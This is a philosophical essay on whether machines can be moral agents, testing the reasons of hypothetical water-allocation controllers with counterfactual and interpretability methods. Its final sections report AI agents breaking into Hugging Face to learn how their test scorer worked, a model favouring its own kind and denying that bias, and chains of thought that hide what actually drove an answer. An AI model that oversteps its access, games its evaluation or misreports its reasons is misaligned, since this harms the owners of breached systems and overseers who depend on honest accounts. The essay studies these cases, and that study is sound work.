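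If a moral agent is simply a source of acts that can be morally assessed, it doesn't need reasons about those it affects, or even the capacity for them. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, whose view Behdadi and Munthe discuss, argue that a machine can do the morally correct thing and justify it by citing an acceptable principle, without the free will or intentionality that responsibility would require. Floridi and Sanders go further, arguing that a machine can be a source of evil without being to blame.

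Behdadi and Munthe see a problem with this. We normally think that if a moral agent does something wrong, the wrong is attributable to the agent, and on some theories the agent then deserves blame. If machines can be moral agents that do wrong but can never deserve blame, these theories are false by definition, which is a strange way to refute them. There may also be a "responsibility gap", in which a machine does wrong and neither it nor any human is answerable.

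We can avoid some of this by calling a source's acts good or bad rather than right or wrong. Version 1 is then a moral agent only in the sense that we can be sorry about what it did.

**A bearer of duties.** A duty not to leave people without water can't guide an agent that can't tell when it is leaving them without any. This rules out Version 1. But a duty-bearer needn't do every act for a reason about somebody, since Kant's shopkeeper fulfils his duty to charge fair prices while thinking about his reputation.

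So a duty-bearer must be able to have reasons that refer to those it affects, but perhaps it is enough to have them the way a deterred prisoner does. Courts don't require more. Marshall and colleagues note that the American legal system generally holds psychopaths criminally responsible, and a person who obeys the law from fear has still obeyed it. But a dog also learns to keep off the sofa, and nobody thinks it has a duty to. A psychopath differs from the dog because he can make a promise, understand that somebody else is relying on it, and follow an argument that he ought to keep it. Much of the disagreement about psychopaths is over whether he must also be able to find that argument compelling. Version 2 is more like the dog, even when it has to take a regulator's penalty into account.

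Gary Watson argued in 1996 that responsibility has two forms. An act is attributable to someone if it expresses what she values or is committed to, and we can then call her cruel, cowardly or generous. She is accountable for it if other people may fairly make demands on her and treat her badly for not meeting them, which requires that she could have recognised and met the demands. A psychopath's cruelty is attributable to him, but Watson thinks he may not be accountable for it, because he can't see other people's moral demands as having any claim on him.

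Shoemaker distinguishes three kinds of responsibility. Attributability again concerns character. Answerability concerns judgement, and an agent is answerable if we can sensibly ask what she thought counted for and against her act. Accountability concerns regard for others, and we hold somebody accountable when we are angry with them for treating us as if we didn't matter. For Shoemaker, that anger may be inappropriate towards someone with a badly impaired capacity for regard, even if we can learn a great deal about his character from his act.

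Some faults require reasons that refer to those affected. Nobody can be cruel to a person he hasn't thought of, though he can be careless or greedy. Answerability doesn't require reasons about anyone. We can ask the roofer why he threw the slate, and "to finish early" is an answer. We then ask why he didn't think of the people in the yard, which only makes sense if he could have. Accountability most clearly requires the ability to consider those affected, and it requires more than the deterred prisoner's version of that ability, because we resent that someone didn't give our interests weight *for our sake*.

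None of these kinds of responsibility requires an agent to do every act for a reason about those the act affects, as the cases of negligence suggested. They differ in what the agent must be *able* to take into account. Version 2 could perhaps be answerable in a limited way, since it has reasons for its plan and we could ask for them, but it makes little sense to resent it.

### Porter on whether a moral machine would be responsible

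Porter treats moral agency as a precondition of moral responsibility, and asks separately whether a machine that was a moral agent would also be responsible. She uses Scanlon's distinction between blameworthiness and attributability, which makes someone open to moral appraisal for a harm.

In one of her examples, an army sends a missile that can find its own target to destroy a terrorist group's munitions factory. Nobody on the ground dies, but debris contaminates a village's only clean water, putting a hundred people in grave danger until aid arrives. No one foresaw this. On Porter's account of delegation, the harm is attributable to the people who used, designed and approved the missile. They are also blameworthy if they were negligent, if they left moral values out of their risk assessment, or if the mission's purpose didn't justify the risk.

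A solicitor's clerk who posts a forged letter can't always put all the blame on the solicitor. Porter thinks a future machine could similarly share responsibility if it had learned to act in genuinely other-regarding ways, though its share would be "minimal" and "marginal".

It is reasonable to give the machine a small share of the blame. A machine that can put another's needs before its own goal could have acted differently for somebody's sake, which is some ground for attributing the harm to it when it doesn't. But a machine that learned to stop for injured pedestrians might not recognise a threat to drinking water, so its share should depend on which harms it can recognise. Its share also needn't reduce that of the people who sent it, just as two people who push a car off a cliff aren't each only half to blame.

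### Asking a different question

Behdadi and Munthe propose that we ask how far machines should take part in human practices that normally assume moral agency, such as holding one another responsible, instead of asking what moral agency requires and whether machines qualify. They think the debate over those requirements has been of little practical help and is confused, because its participants often use different concepts of moral agency without noticing. The question they propose is ethical, and people could discuss it without using the term "moral agent".

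Behdadi and Munthe mention several answers that others have begun to work out. Sven Nyholm suggests that machines which collaborate with people might share agency and responsibility with them. John Sullins compares machines to dogs that people breed and train for particular tasks. For very advanced machines, Behdadi and Munthe think a better comparison may be with children, whom we treat as more responsible as they grow up. They would also rather treat some machines as moral agents by mistake than exclude a machine that is one.

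Much of this is sensible. The two sides may disagree less about Version 1 than they seem to, since by "moral agent" one may mean a source of harm and the other a target of blame. The farming company still has to decide what to do about its controllers.

But a decision about which practices should include a machine depends on facts about the machine. Suppose a patient dies because a program put her too low on a waiting list, and the hospital holds a meeting where staff address the program as they would a colleague. This would have some point if what they told it about the woman changed how it ranked other patients, including those whose cases were unlike hers. If it only stored the words, the meeting would be a performance, and her father, who came to hear somebody acknowledge what had happened to her, would be right to feel cheated.

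Caution also has drawbacks on both sides. People who blame a machine may stop looking for the manager who bought it. Behdadi and Munthe can take this into account because they weigh the effects of each practice, but to do that they need to know how the machine works.

They also admit that their approach faces what they call a demarcation problem. Any standard that excludes machines from our practices may also exclude some people who should be included, and any standard that includes those people may also include machines that we don't have the same reasons to include. For example, if we require affective empathy, we may have to stop holding many psychopaths responsible. If we require only the ability to say which acts are wrong, a program that has learned how people use the word "wrong" will pass as easily as the prisoners did.

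## How to tell what a machine's reasons are about

We know what motivates each of the farming company's four controllers only because their descriptions include it. With a real machine, somebody has to find out, and there has to be a fact to find. If nothing determines whether a machine's state is about families or about numbers in a column, we can't say whether its reasons concern those it affects, or whether it could have had reasons that did.

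### Borrowed meaning

Suppose an engineer finds a quantity labeled "household loss" in the program of Version 3, which counts the households' loss against a plan. The label means something to people who read the program, and it is good evidence of what the programmer had in mind, but that doesn't show that it means anything to the machine. If the engineer changed the label to "wheat price" throughout, the machine would open the same gates at the same hours.

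Ink marks on a map are about a coastline because people draw them and read them that way. Philosophers call this derived intentionality. A state with original intentionality is about something without getting its meaning from anyone. Nye and Yoldas (2021), in *Artificial Moral Patients*, add that such a state can be mistaken. Following the philosopher Fred Dretske, they point out that tree rings indicate a tree's age but aren't in error if their number fails to match it. A forester who counts the rings and believes that the tree is 80 years old can be wrong.

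John Haugeland used this distinction to ask what a machine would need to think, and John Searle used a similar one to argue that computers don't think. In Searle's thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese notes by following rules about the shapes of the characters. People outside read sensible replies, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that because a computer also handles symbols by their shape, any meaning they have comes from us. Some critics reply that the whole system could understand Chinese even if the man doesn't. Others reply that a robot could give its symbols meaning by connecting them to cameras and arms.

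The states Powers calls external get their meaning from us in much the same way. He finds external intentionality in every designed object, even a shovel, whose handle is "about" the hand that will hold it. The internal states he requires of a moral agent must have their content whether or not anybody reads them, so the "household loss" quantity doesn't qualify just by being inside Version 3 and helping to move its gates.

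### An obstacle that is always a person

Philosophers have several theories of what gives a state its content, and they can disagree about machines.

Suppose a warehouse robot uses a map to steer around the shelves, and only people ever get in its way. Whenever someone does, a certain internal state becomes active and the robot stops. That state might be about people or only about obstacles. If it is only about obstacles, the robot doesn't stop for a patient-referring reason, even though it has only ever stopped for people.

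On a causal-covariation theory, a state is about whatever reliably causes it. In the robot's record, the state has coincided perfectly with both people and obstacles, so we have to ask what *would* activate it. If a fallen crate would and a worker on a ladder beside the aisle wouldn't, the state covaries with obstacles. The theory has trouble explaining error, though. If a mannequin would sometimes activate a state that is supposed to detect people, the state covaries with people and mannequins together, so it seems to be correct when a mannequin activates it. Jerry Fodor proposed that this activation counts as an error if mannequins activate the state only because people do, and not the other way round.

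Functional-role theories instead hold that a state's content depends on what the state does in combination with others, though the content is not itself that role. Nye and Yoldas defend one called success semantics, which J. T. Whyte developed. Roughly, a state represents that something is true if the state and the system's goals together tend to cause behaviour that would achieve those goals if it were true. Suppose the warehouse robot's goal is to get its box to the loading bay undamaged. Stopping serves this goal if there is something solid ahead, whether or not that thing can feel pain. So the state that makes the robot stop is about obstacles. There would be more reason to think it was about people if the robot also used it to predict that the thing in front would walk away, or to fetch help when the thing lay still.

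This account explains representations partly by goals, so it needs a way to say what goals are about. Whyte identifies what the most basic goals are about by what satisfies them. Tasting cherries ends a craving for cherries and makes a person more likely to repeat whatever got her the cherries. A blow to the stomach may also end the craving, but it doesn't make her more likely to seek another blow. Suppose Version 3 learned its concern for the households from a water meter outside each house. If a faulty meter that reads "full" satisfies the machine and reinforces its behaviour just as well as a running tap, its goal may be about the meters rather than the households.

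On teleological theories, a state is about whatever it has the function of detecting, and it gets that function from its history. If the warehouse robot's makers added the state because an earlier model had crushed someone's foot, the state is about people, and if a crate activates it, that is an error. If they wanted to protect the robot's bumper, the state is about obstacles. But if the robot learned to stop by trial and error in this same warehouse, its training rewarded detecting people and detecting obstacles equally, so its history doesn't determine which the state is about. Philosophers have long had the same problem with frogs, which snap at small dark moving things, most of which have been flies.

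The case where the makers wanted to protect people's feet brings back the worry about borrowed meaning, because the robot's function comes from the makers' intentions. If the robot treats a person exactly as it would treat a crate, its state may be about people on a teleological theory but about obstacles on a functional-role theory. The functional-role answer seems more relevant to the content view, which requires a reason to present the patient as somebody who can be harmed or helped. If the robot's reason is the same for a person and a crate, it doesn't present the person that way, even if the robot was meant to protect people.

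Nye and Yoldas think that some machines' states have no determinate content. A person can combine the idea of moving a chess piece with ideas unrelated to chess, but a chess program's states work only within the game. They argue that we describe those states as being about pieces and captures because of our own purposes. In 2021 they thought it extremely unlikely that any existing AI system had states with determinate content, because AI systems performed such a narrow range of tasks. That reason is weaker now that a single language model can write software, discuss a bereavement and plan a journey, although flexibility with words may not be the kind of flexibility that gives states determinate content.

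If they are right about the chess program, the effects view has a problem too, because a machine whose states aren't determinately about anything has no beliefs about wheat, and so no reasons of its own for opening a gate.

### Whether anyone can check

Tollon (2019), in *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, argues that it is a mistake to require inner states for moral agency because of the problem of other minds. Each of us has direct access only to our own mind, so nobody can check whether another being has the required states. *Do others mind?* (2021) makes the same case and proposes a functional account instead, on which a machine could one day be responsible for something that no human is responsible for. Powers also starts from the fact that we have direct access only to our own minds, but still requires inner states for moral agency.

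The objection is most persuasive against a requirement of consciousness, the requirement Tollon has particularly in mind, because a being might behave just like someone in pain and feel nothing. A state's content is less private than feeling, at least on the theories above, because an investigator can find out what activates the state, which other states it combines with, and how the machine came to have it. She can also copy the machine, run the copies in different valleys and change one state at a time, none of which she could do with a person.

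Something can also be a condition of moral agency even if we can't check whether a machine meets it. When a couple die of the same poison, we may never learn whether the husband put it in the wine on purpose, but whether he was a murderer still depends on that. A functional account faces uncertainty too, since two machines that have behaved alike so far may behave differently tomorrow.

Even so, a machine's reasons may be harder to judge than another person's. When a friend says she stopped because a child was crying, we believe her partly because her body and upbringing are much like ours. A language model has learned from a huge number of sentences in which people explain their actions, so it could produce a sentence like hers whatever caused its behaviour. It is therefore better to begin with tests that don't rely on a machine's account of itself.

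### If the harm were going to happen anyway

Like Bratman's marks of intention, the formal tests that computer scientists have proposed depend on what an agent would do if circumstances changed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that someone who acts to bring about a result wouldn't do so if the act made no difference to that result. They describe an agent by the probabilities it gives to different ways the world might be and the value, or utility, it gives to each outcome. They assume that it picks the act with the highest expected utility. Such an agent intends to affect an outcome by doing A if some alternative B would be at least as good once we hold the outcome fixed:

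*expected utility of A ≤ expected utility of B, with the outcome set to what it would be under A*

In their example, Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, is having lunch with Sibella. Louis would still plant the bomb if Sibella were going to die anyway, but not if Rufus were, so he intends Rufus's death and not Sibella's. If he wanted both dead, testing one death at a time would give the wrong answer, because the other death would still be reason enough to plant the bomb. Under the definition, he therefore intends to affect everything in the smallest set of outcomes that would remove his reason for acting if they were going to happen anyway.

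*The Reasons that Agents Act* builds on this definition but changes which results count as intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner counted a result as intended only if it was the best one the agent thought possible. Suppose a program recommends videos to keep people watching, and a user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which is the best result for the program. On the older definition, the program intends the viewing that happens while the user is asleep, which it can't affect, and doesn't intend the viewing it causes. On the newer definition, it intends only the viewing it causes.

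Suppose the controllers choose between plan A, which yields 100 units of wheat and deprives the 40 households of water, and plan B, which yields 97 units and deprives nobody.

Version 2 values only the wheat, so it picks A. If someone upstream were closing a dam, the households would lose their water whatever the machine did. Plan A would still be worth 100 and plan B 97, so Version 2 would still pick A, which shows that it wasn't trying to bring about the households' loss. If the harvest were going to be 100 under either plan, B would be just as good as A, so Version 2 did intend the harvest.

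Version 3 subtracts a weight *w* for each household that loses its water, so plan A is worth 100 − 40*w*. Plan B is still worth 97, so the machine switches to B once *w* is more than 0.075. At a weight of 0.05, A is worth 98 and the machine picks it. If the households were going to lose their water under either plan, B would fall to 95 and the machine would still pick A, so the loss is a side effect here as well. At a weight of 0.1, the machine picks B. If the households were sure to keep their water under either plan, it would go back to A for the extra wheat, so it chose B to spare them.

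In Version 4, 10 of plan A's 100 units come from land that becomes free when the households leave. If they are going to leave anyway, the land will be free under plan B too. Plan B then yields 107 units, more than plan A's 100. So Version 4 chose A partly to make them leave.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan B if the households will lose their water and leave anyway | Did the machine intend the harm? |
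|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2 | 100 | 97 | 97 | No |
| Version 3, weight 0.05 | 98 | 97 | 95 | No |
| Version 3, weight 0.1 | 96 | 97 | 93 | It picks B and does no harm |
| Version 4 | 100 | 97 | 107 | Yes |

Like Bratman's marks, the test separates Version 4 from the others but not Version 2 from the low-weight Version 3. An investigator can tell those two apart by making the harm larger. With a weight of 0.05, Version 3 will abandon plan A once the plan would deprive more than 60 households, while Version 2 never will. She can't rule out every weight this way, but the ones she would miss are hardly worth finding, since a weight of 0.00001 would make no difference until 300,000 households were at risk.

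A controller that passes the test has at least one reason that is about those it affects, but a single rule about dry households would be enough to pass. To look for a wider capacity to respond to moral reasons, the investigator would have to test it with harms that nobody had listed.

Fixing or enlarging the harm will not distinguish Version 1 from Version 2, since both stick to plan A throughout. The regulator's penalty for dry villages would distinguish them, since only Version 2 could respond to it.

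### Which variables to test

The result also depends on how the investigator describes the outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop. If the model has one variable for the trolley hitting the man and another for his death, whoever diverts it intends it to hit him but doesn't intend his death. If the model has only a variable for his death, that person intends his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intentions depend on the model, and suggest that the second model suits a person who can't imagine the man surviving.

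The same choice arises for Version 4. We can describe its goal as families leaving their homes or as plots falling vacant. If we separate the vacant plots from the families' distress, the machine intends the vacancies but not the distress, because the distress frees no land. Which description fits depends on how the machine represents the households. This is again a question about content, which the formal test can't answer by itself.

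An investigator may not know a machine's utilities, so *The Reasons that Agents Act* also offers a behavioural version of the test. The investigator guarantees an outcome and watches whether the machine then acts differently. This version agrees with the original if the machine would choose the best act in every altered situation and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

For example, one program learned to play CoinRun, a simple video game, on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the program ignored the coin and ran to the end. Programs that had trained with coins in many places did go for the coin. In the first program's training, reaching the coin and reaching the end had always gone together, just as people and obstacles do in the warehouse. The researchers separated the two and so found out which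 one the program was pursuing.

The results for GPT-4, a language model from 2023, are harder to interpret. When a user wrote that he might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, it advised him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural test, GPT-4 had intended him to get medical attention, which would be an intention about a patient and apparently a kind one. But a model that had only learned which advice usually follows which sentence might give the same two answers.

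In another trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. The test implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions to teach him. *The Reasons that Agents Act* considers two explanations. Perhaps GPT-4 didn't recognise what the instructions were for until the user's added sentence named the explosive, in which case the test is wrong. Or perhaps it did, and the name changed how it balanced being helpful against avoiding harm, in which case teaching him may have been intentional after all. Either way, a sentence that an investigator adds to fix one outcome can change other things too, which is a serious problem for testing systems whose whole situation consists of text.

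### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

Asking a machine for its reasons would be much easier than working them out another way. Many language models write out a "chain of thought" before they answer, and it often reads like a list of the considerations that led to the answer.

*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how language models reason, reports substantial evidence that the reasoning they write out is often a rationalisation. In one study, models changed their answers when researchers reordered the options in a multiple-choice question, then gave logical-sounding reasons that didn't mention the order. In work from 2025, models given the correct answer as a hint often made up a derivation without acknowledging the hint.

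Something can influence a model's choices without leaving a trace in the text. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), researchers had a model write passages about different zones. They then altered its internal activity in a positive or negative direction while it processed the text about one zone, and stopped altering it before the model made a choice. The words stayed the same, but the alteration affected the choice, and stronger alterations had stronger effects.

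What a model writes in its reasoning can be among the causes of what it does, even while other causes go unmentioned. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an experiment with 240 unfinished stretches of reasoning. The researchers added a sentence to each stating that the model's second-choice action was the correct one, and this shifted the model towards that action. A comparison with neutral sentences of similar form indicated that the shift was mainly due to the added sentence's meaning. The effect was weaker later in the reasoning, perhaps because the model had largely settled on an action by then.

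*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) lists completeness as a condition for a faithful explanation. Completeness matters here because different controllers could truthfully give the same incomplete explanation. Version 2 and a low-weight Version 3 could both truthfully write, "I considered the households and chose plan A for the harvest," if considering the households only means having predicted what would happen to them.

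*Position* (2026) proposes that it is more useful to treat a stated reason as a prediction. The investigator writes a new prompt that changes the factor cited as decisive, then checks whether the model's behaviour changes as its reasoning implied. If a controller's stated reason for choosing plan B is to protect the households, she can move them out of the valley in the prompt and see whether the controller goes back to plan A.

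Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied something close to the regard condition, though the possible patients were other AI systems, not people. They define welfare regard as a disposition to consider how one's actions might benefit or harm others for their own sake. They put five recent language models into seven work situations. In one, a shared computer queue had just enough capacity for a model's own jobs before a deadline, and another model couldn't run anything unless the first gave up some of its places. In another, a model could comfort or help a system that was struggling with a mathematical proof.

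The models often behaved considerately, but the researchers call this *apparent* regard. A model might share its capacity as a means to some larger goal, or avoid anything that resembles harm without thinking of a victim.

Their results also show why it isn't enough to ask a model about its reasons. Claude Opus 4.8, an AI model made by Anthropic, showed more regard for other copies of Claude than for models from other families. When the other system was a Claude, Opus 4.8 acknowledged this bias in 10% of cases, denied it in 3%, and usually didn't mention the other system's identity.

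The models also designed experiments that might distress other models, and Cassel and colleagues recorded how often the designs included protections that nobody had requested. When the experiment gave its subjects an impossible task, the models added protections 3% of the time if the purpose was to measure cheating, and 43% of the time if the user was only curious. This looks like weighing the distress against the purpose of the experiment, since curiosity is a weak reason to cause distress. But the models also added protections more often when the user described the work as research on AI welfare, so they may partly have been responding to the word "welfare".

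### Looking inside

A better way to find out whether a concern for others moves a model is to find the concern inside it and change it.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, tried this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model whose internal workings researchers can inspect. The model played the Dictator Game, in which a player receives 100 units of money and decides how much to give an anonymous stranger. With neutral instructions, it gave 46.4% on average. It gave 49.1% when the instructions described it as generous and 22.1% when they described it as selfish.

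The researchers then broke the model's internal activity into simpler components called features and picked out the 2,048 that differed most between the generous and the selfish instructions. One group of 328 was most active in tasks that require several steps of reasoning. When the researchers gave the model generous instructions but set these 328 features to their values under selfish instructions, giving fell by 10.3 percentage points. Doing the same to a random selection of other features from the 2,048 reduced giving by only 0.6 points.

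The researchers also combined the features into a single direction in the model's activity and pushed the model along it in other games. In the Trust Game, a player decides how much to invest with someone who may return part of the proceeds. The model's average investment rose from 16.4% to 43.2% when they pushed it in the generous direction, and fell to 2.8% when they pushed it the other way. Its answers to three arithmetic puzzles hardly changed, so the push wasn't just making it produce bigger numbers.

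This is good evidence that features inside the model affect how it treats other players, but much weaker evidence that those features are about the players' welfare. The researchers found that the fairness features made words such as "split" and "equal" more likely, and the self-interest features made words such as "zero" and "minimal" more likely. Changing features related to emotion had little effect. These results are consistent with a model that has learned that players should divide money evenly but does not represent the stranger as somebody who could use it. In the Dictator Game, dividing the money equally also benefits the stranger. A further experiment could separate equal division from the stranger's good by telling the model that the money would harm him, for instance because he is a gambler trying to stop.

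One can also read too much into the effects of pushing a model. *Social Priors* (2026) reports pushing a model along directions linked to emotions, by up to four times the difference between its prosocial and antisocial versions. The amounts of money it transferred to others changed by at most 13 cents, though stronger pushes had more effect. A representation may therefore change a model's behaviour under extreme treatment but have little effect in ordinary use. This worry applies less to Zhang and colleagues' first intervention, because they set the features to values the model had itself produced under other instructions.

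*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) sets a helpful standard, though it concerns models' preferences between tasks rather than anyone's welfare. It holds that an internal state evaluates a task if the state predicts what the model prefers, changes when the preference changes, and alters the model's choices when researchers alter the state. A representation of people's welfare that moved a model in the way the content view requires should pass the same three tests. It should also respond to what is good or bad for a person even when the usual words for it are missing.

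### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

Investigators may have to infer a machine's reasons after it has done harm. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a brief independent investigation of the OpenAI agents that had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. It concluded that the agents seemed mainly motivated by learning how the scorer in their test worked.

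If METR is right, the agents broke in to get information about their test. That motive doesn't refer to the people whose systems they entered. In this respect the agents resemble both Version 1 and Version 2 of the controller. To tell which they are closer to, we would also need to know whether they represented those people as having anything to lose.

Their behaviour towards one another is just as ambiguous. According to Cassel and colleagues, METR found that some agents joined in from a general inclination to help their peers, and gave up some of their own score to do so. This looks like concern for others, though Cassel and colleagues point out that the agents may have treated the whole group as themselves.

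An account of what mainly moved a group of agents also may not hold for each one, and their messages to each other may have left out some of the causes. To test METR's conclusion, investigators could rerun the evaluation in a sealed copy of the network and tell the agents at the start how the scorer works. If the agents no longer broke in, that would support the conclusion. To learn whether harm to outsiders affected the agents' decisions at all, the investigators would have to change the harm instead, for example by making it clear that the break-in would shut down a hospital's records. An agent that stopped might still be avoiding a word it had learned to associate with trouble, so the investigators would need to describe the patients in several ways, including some that didn't mention a hospital.
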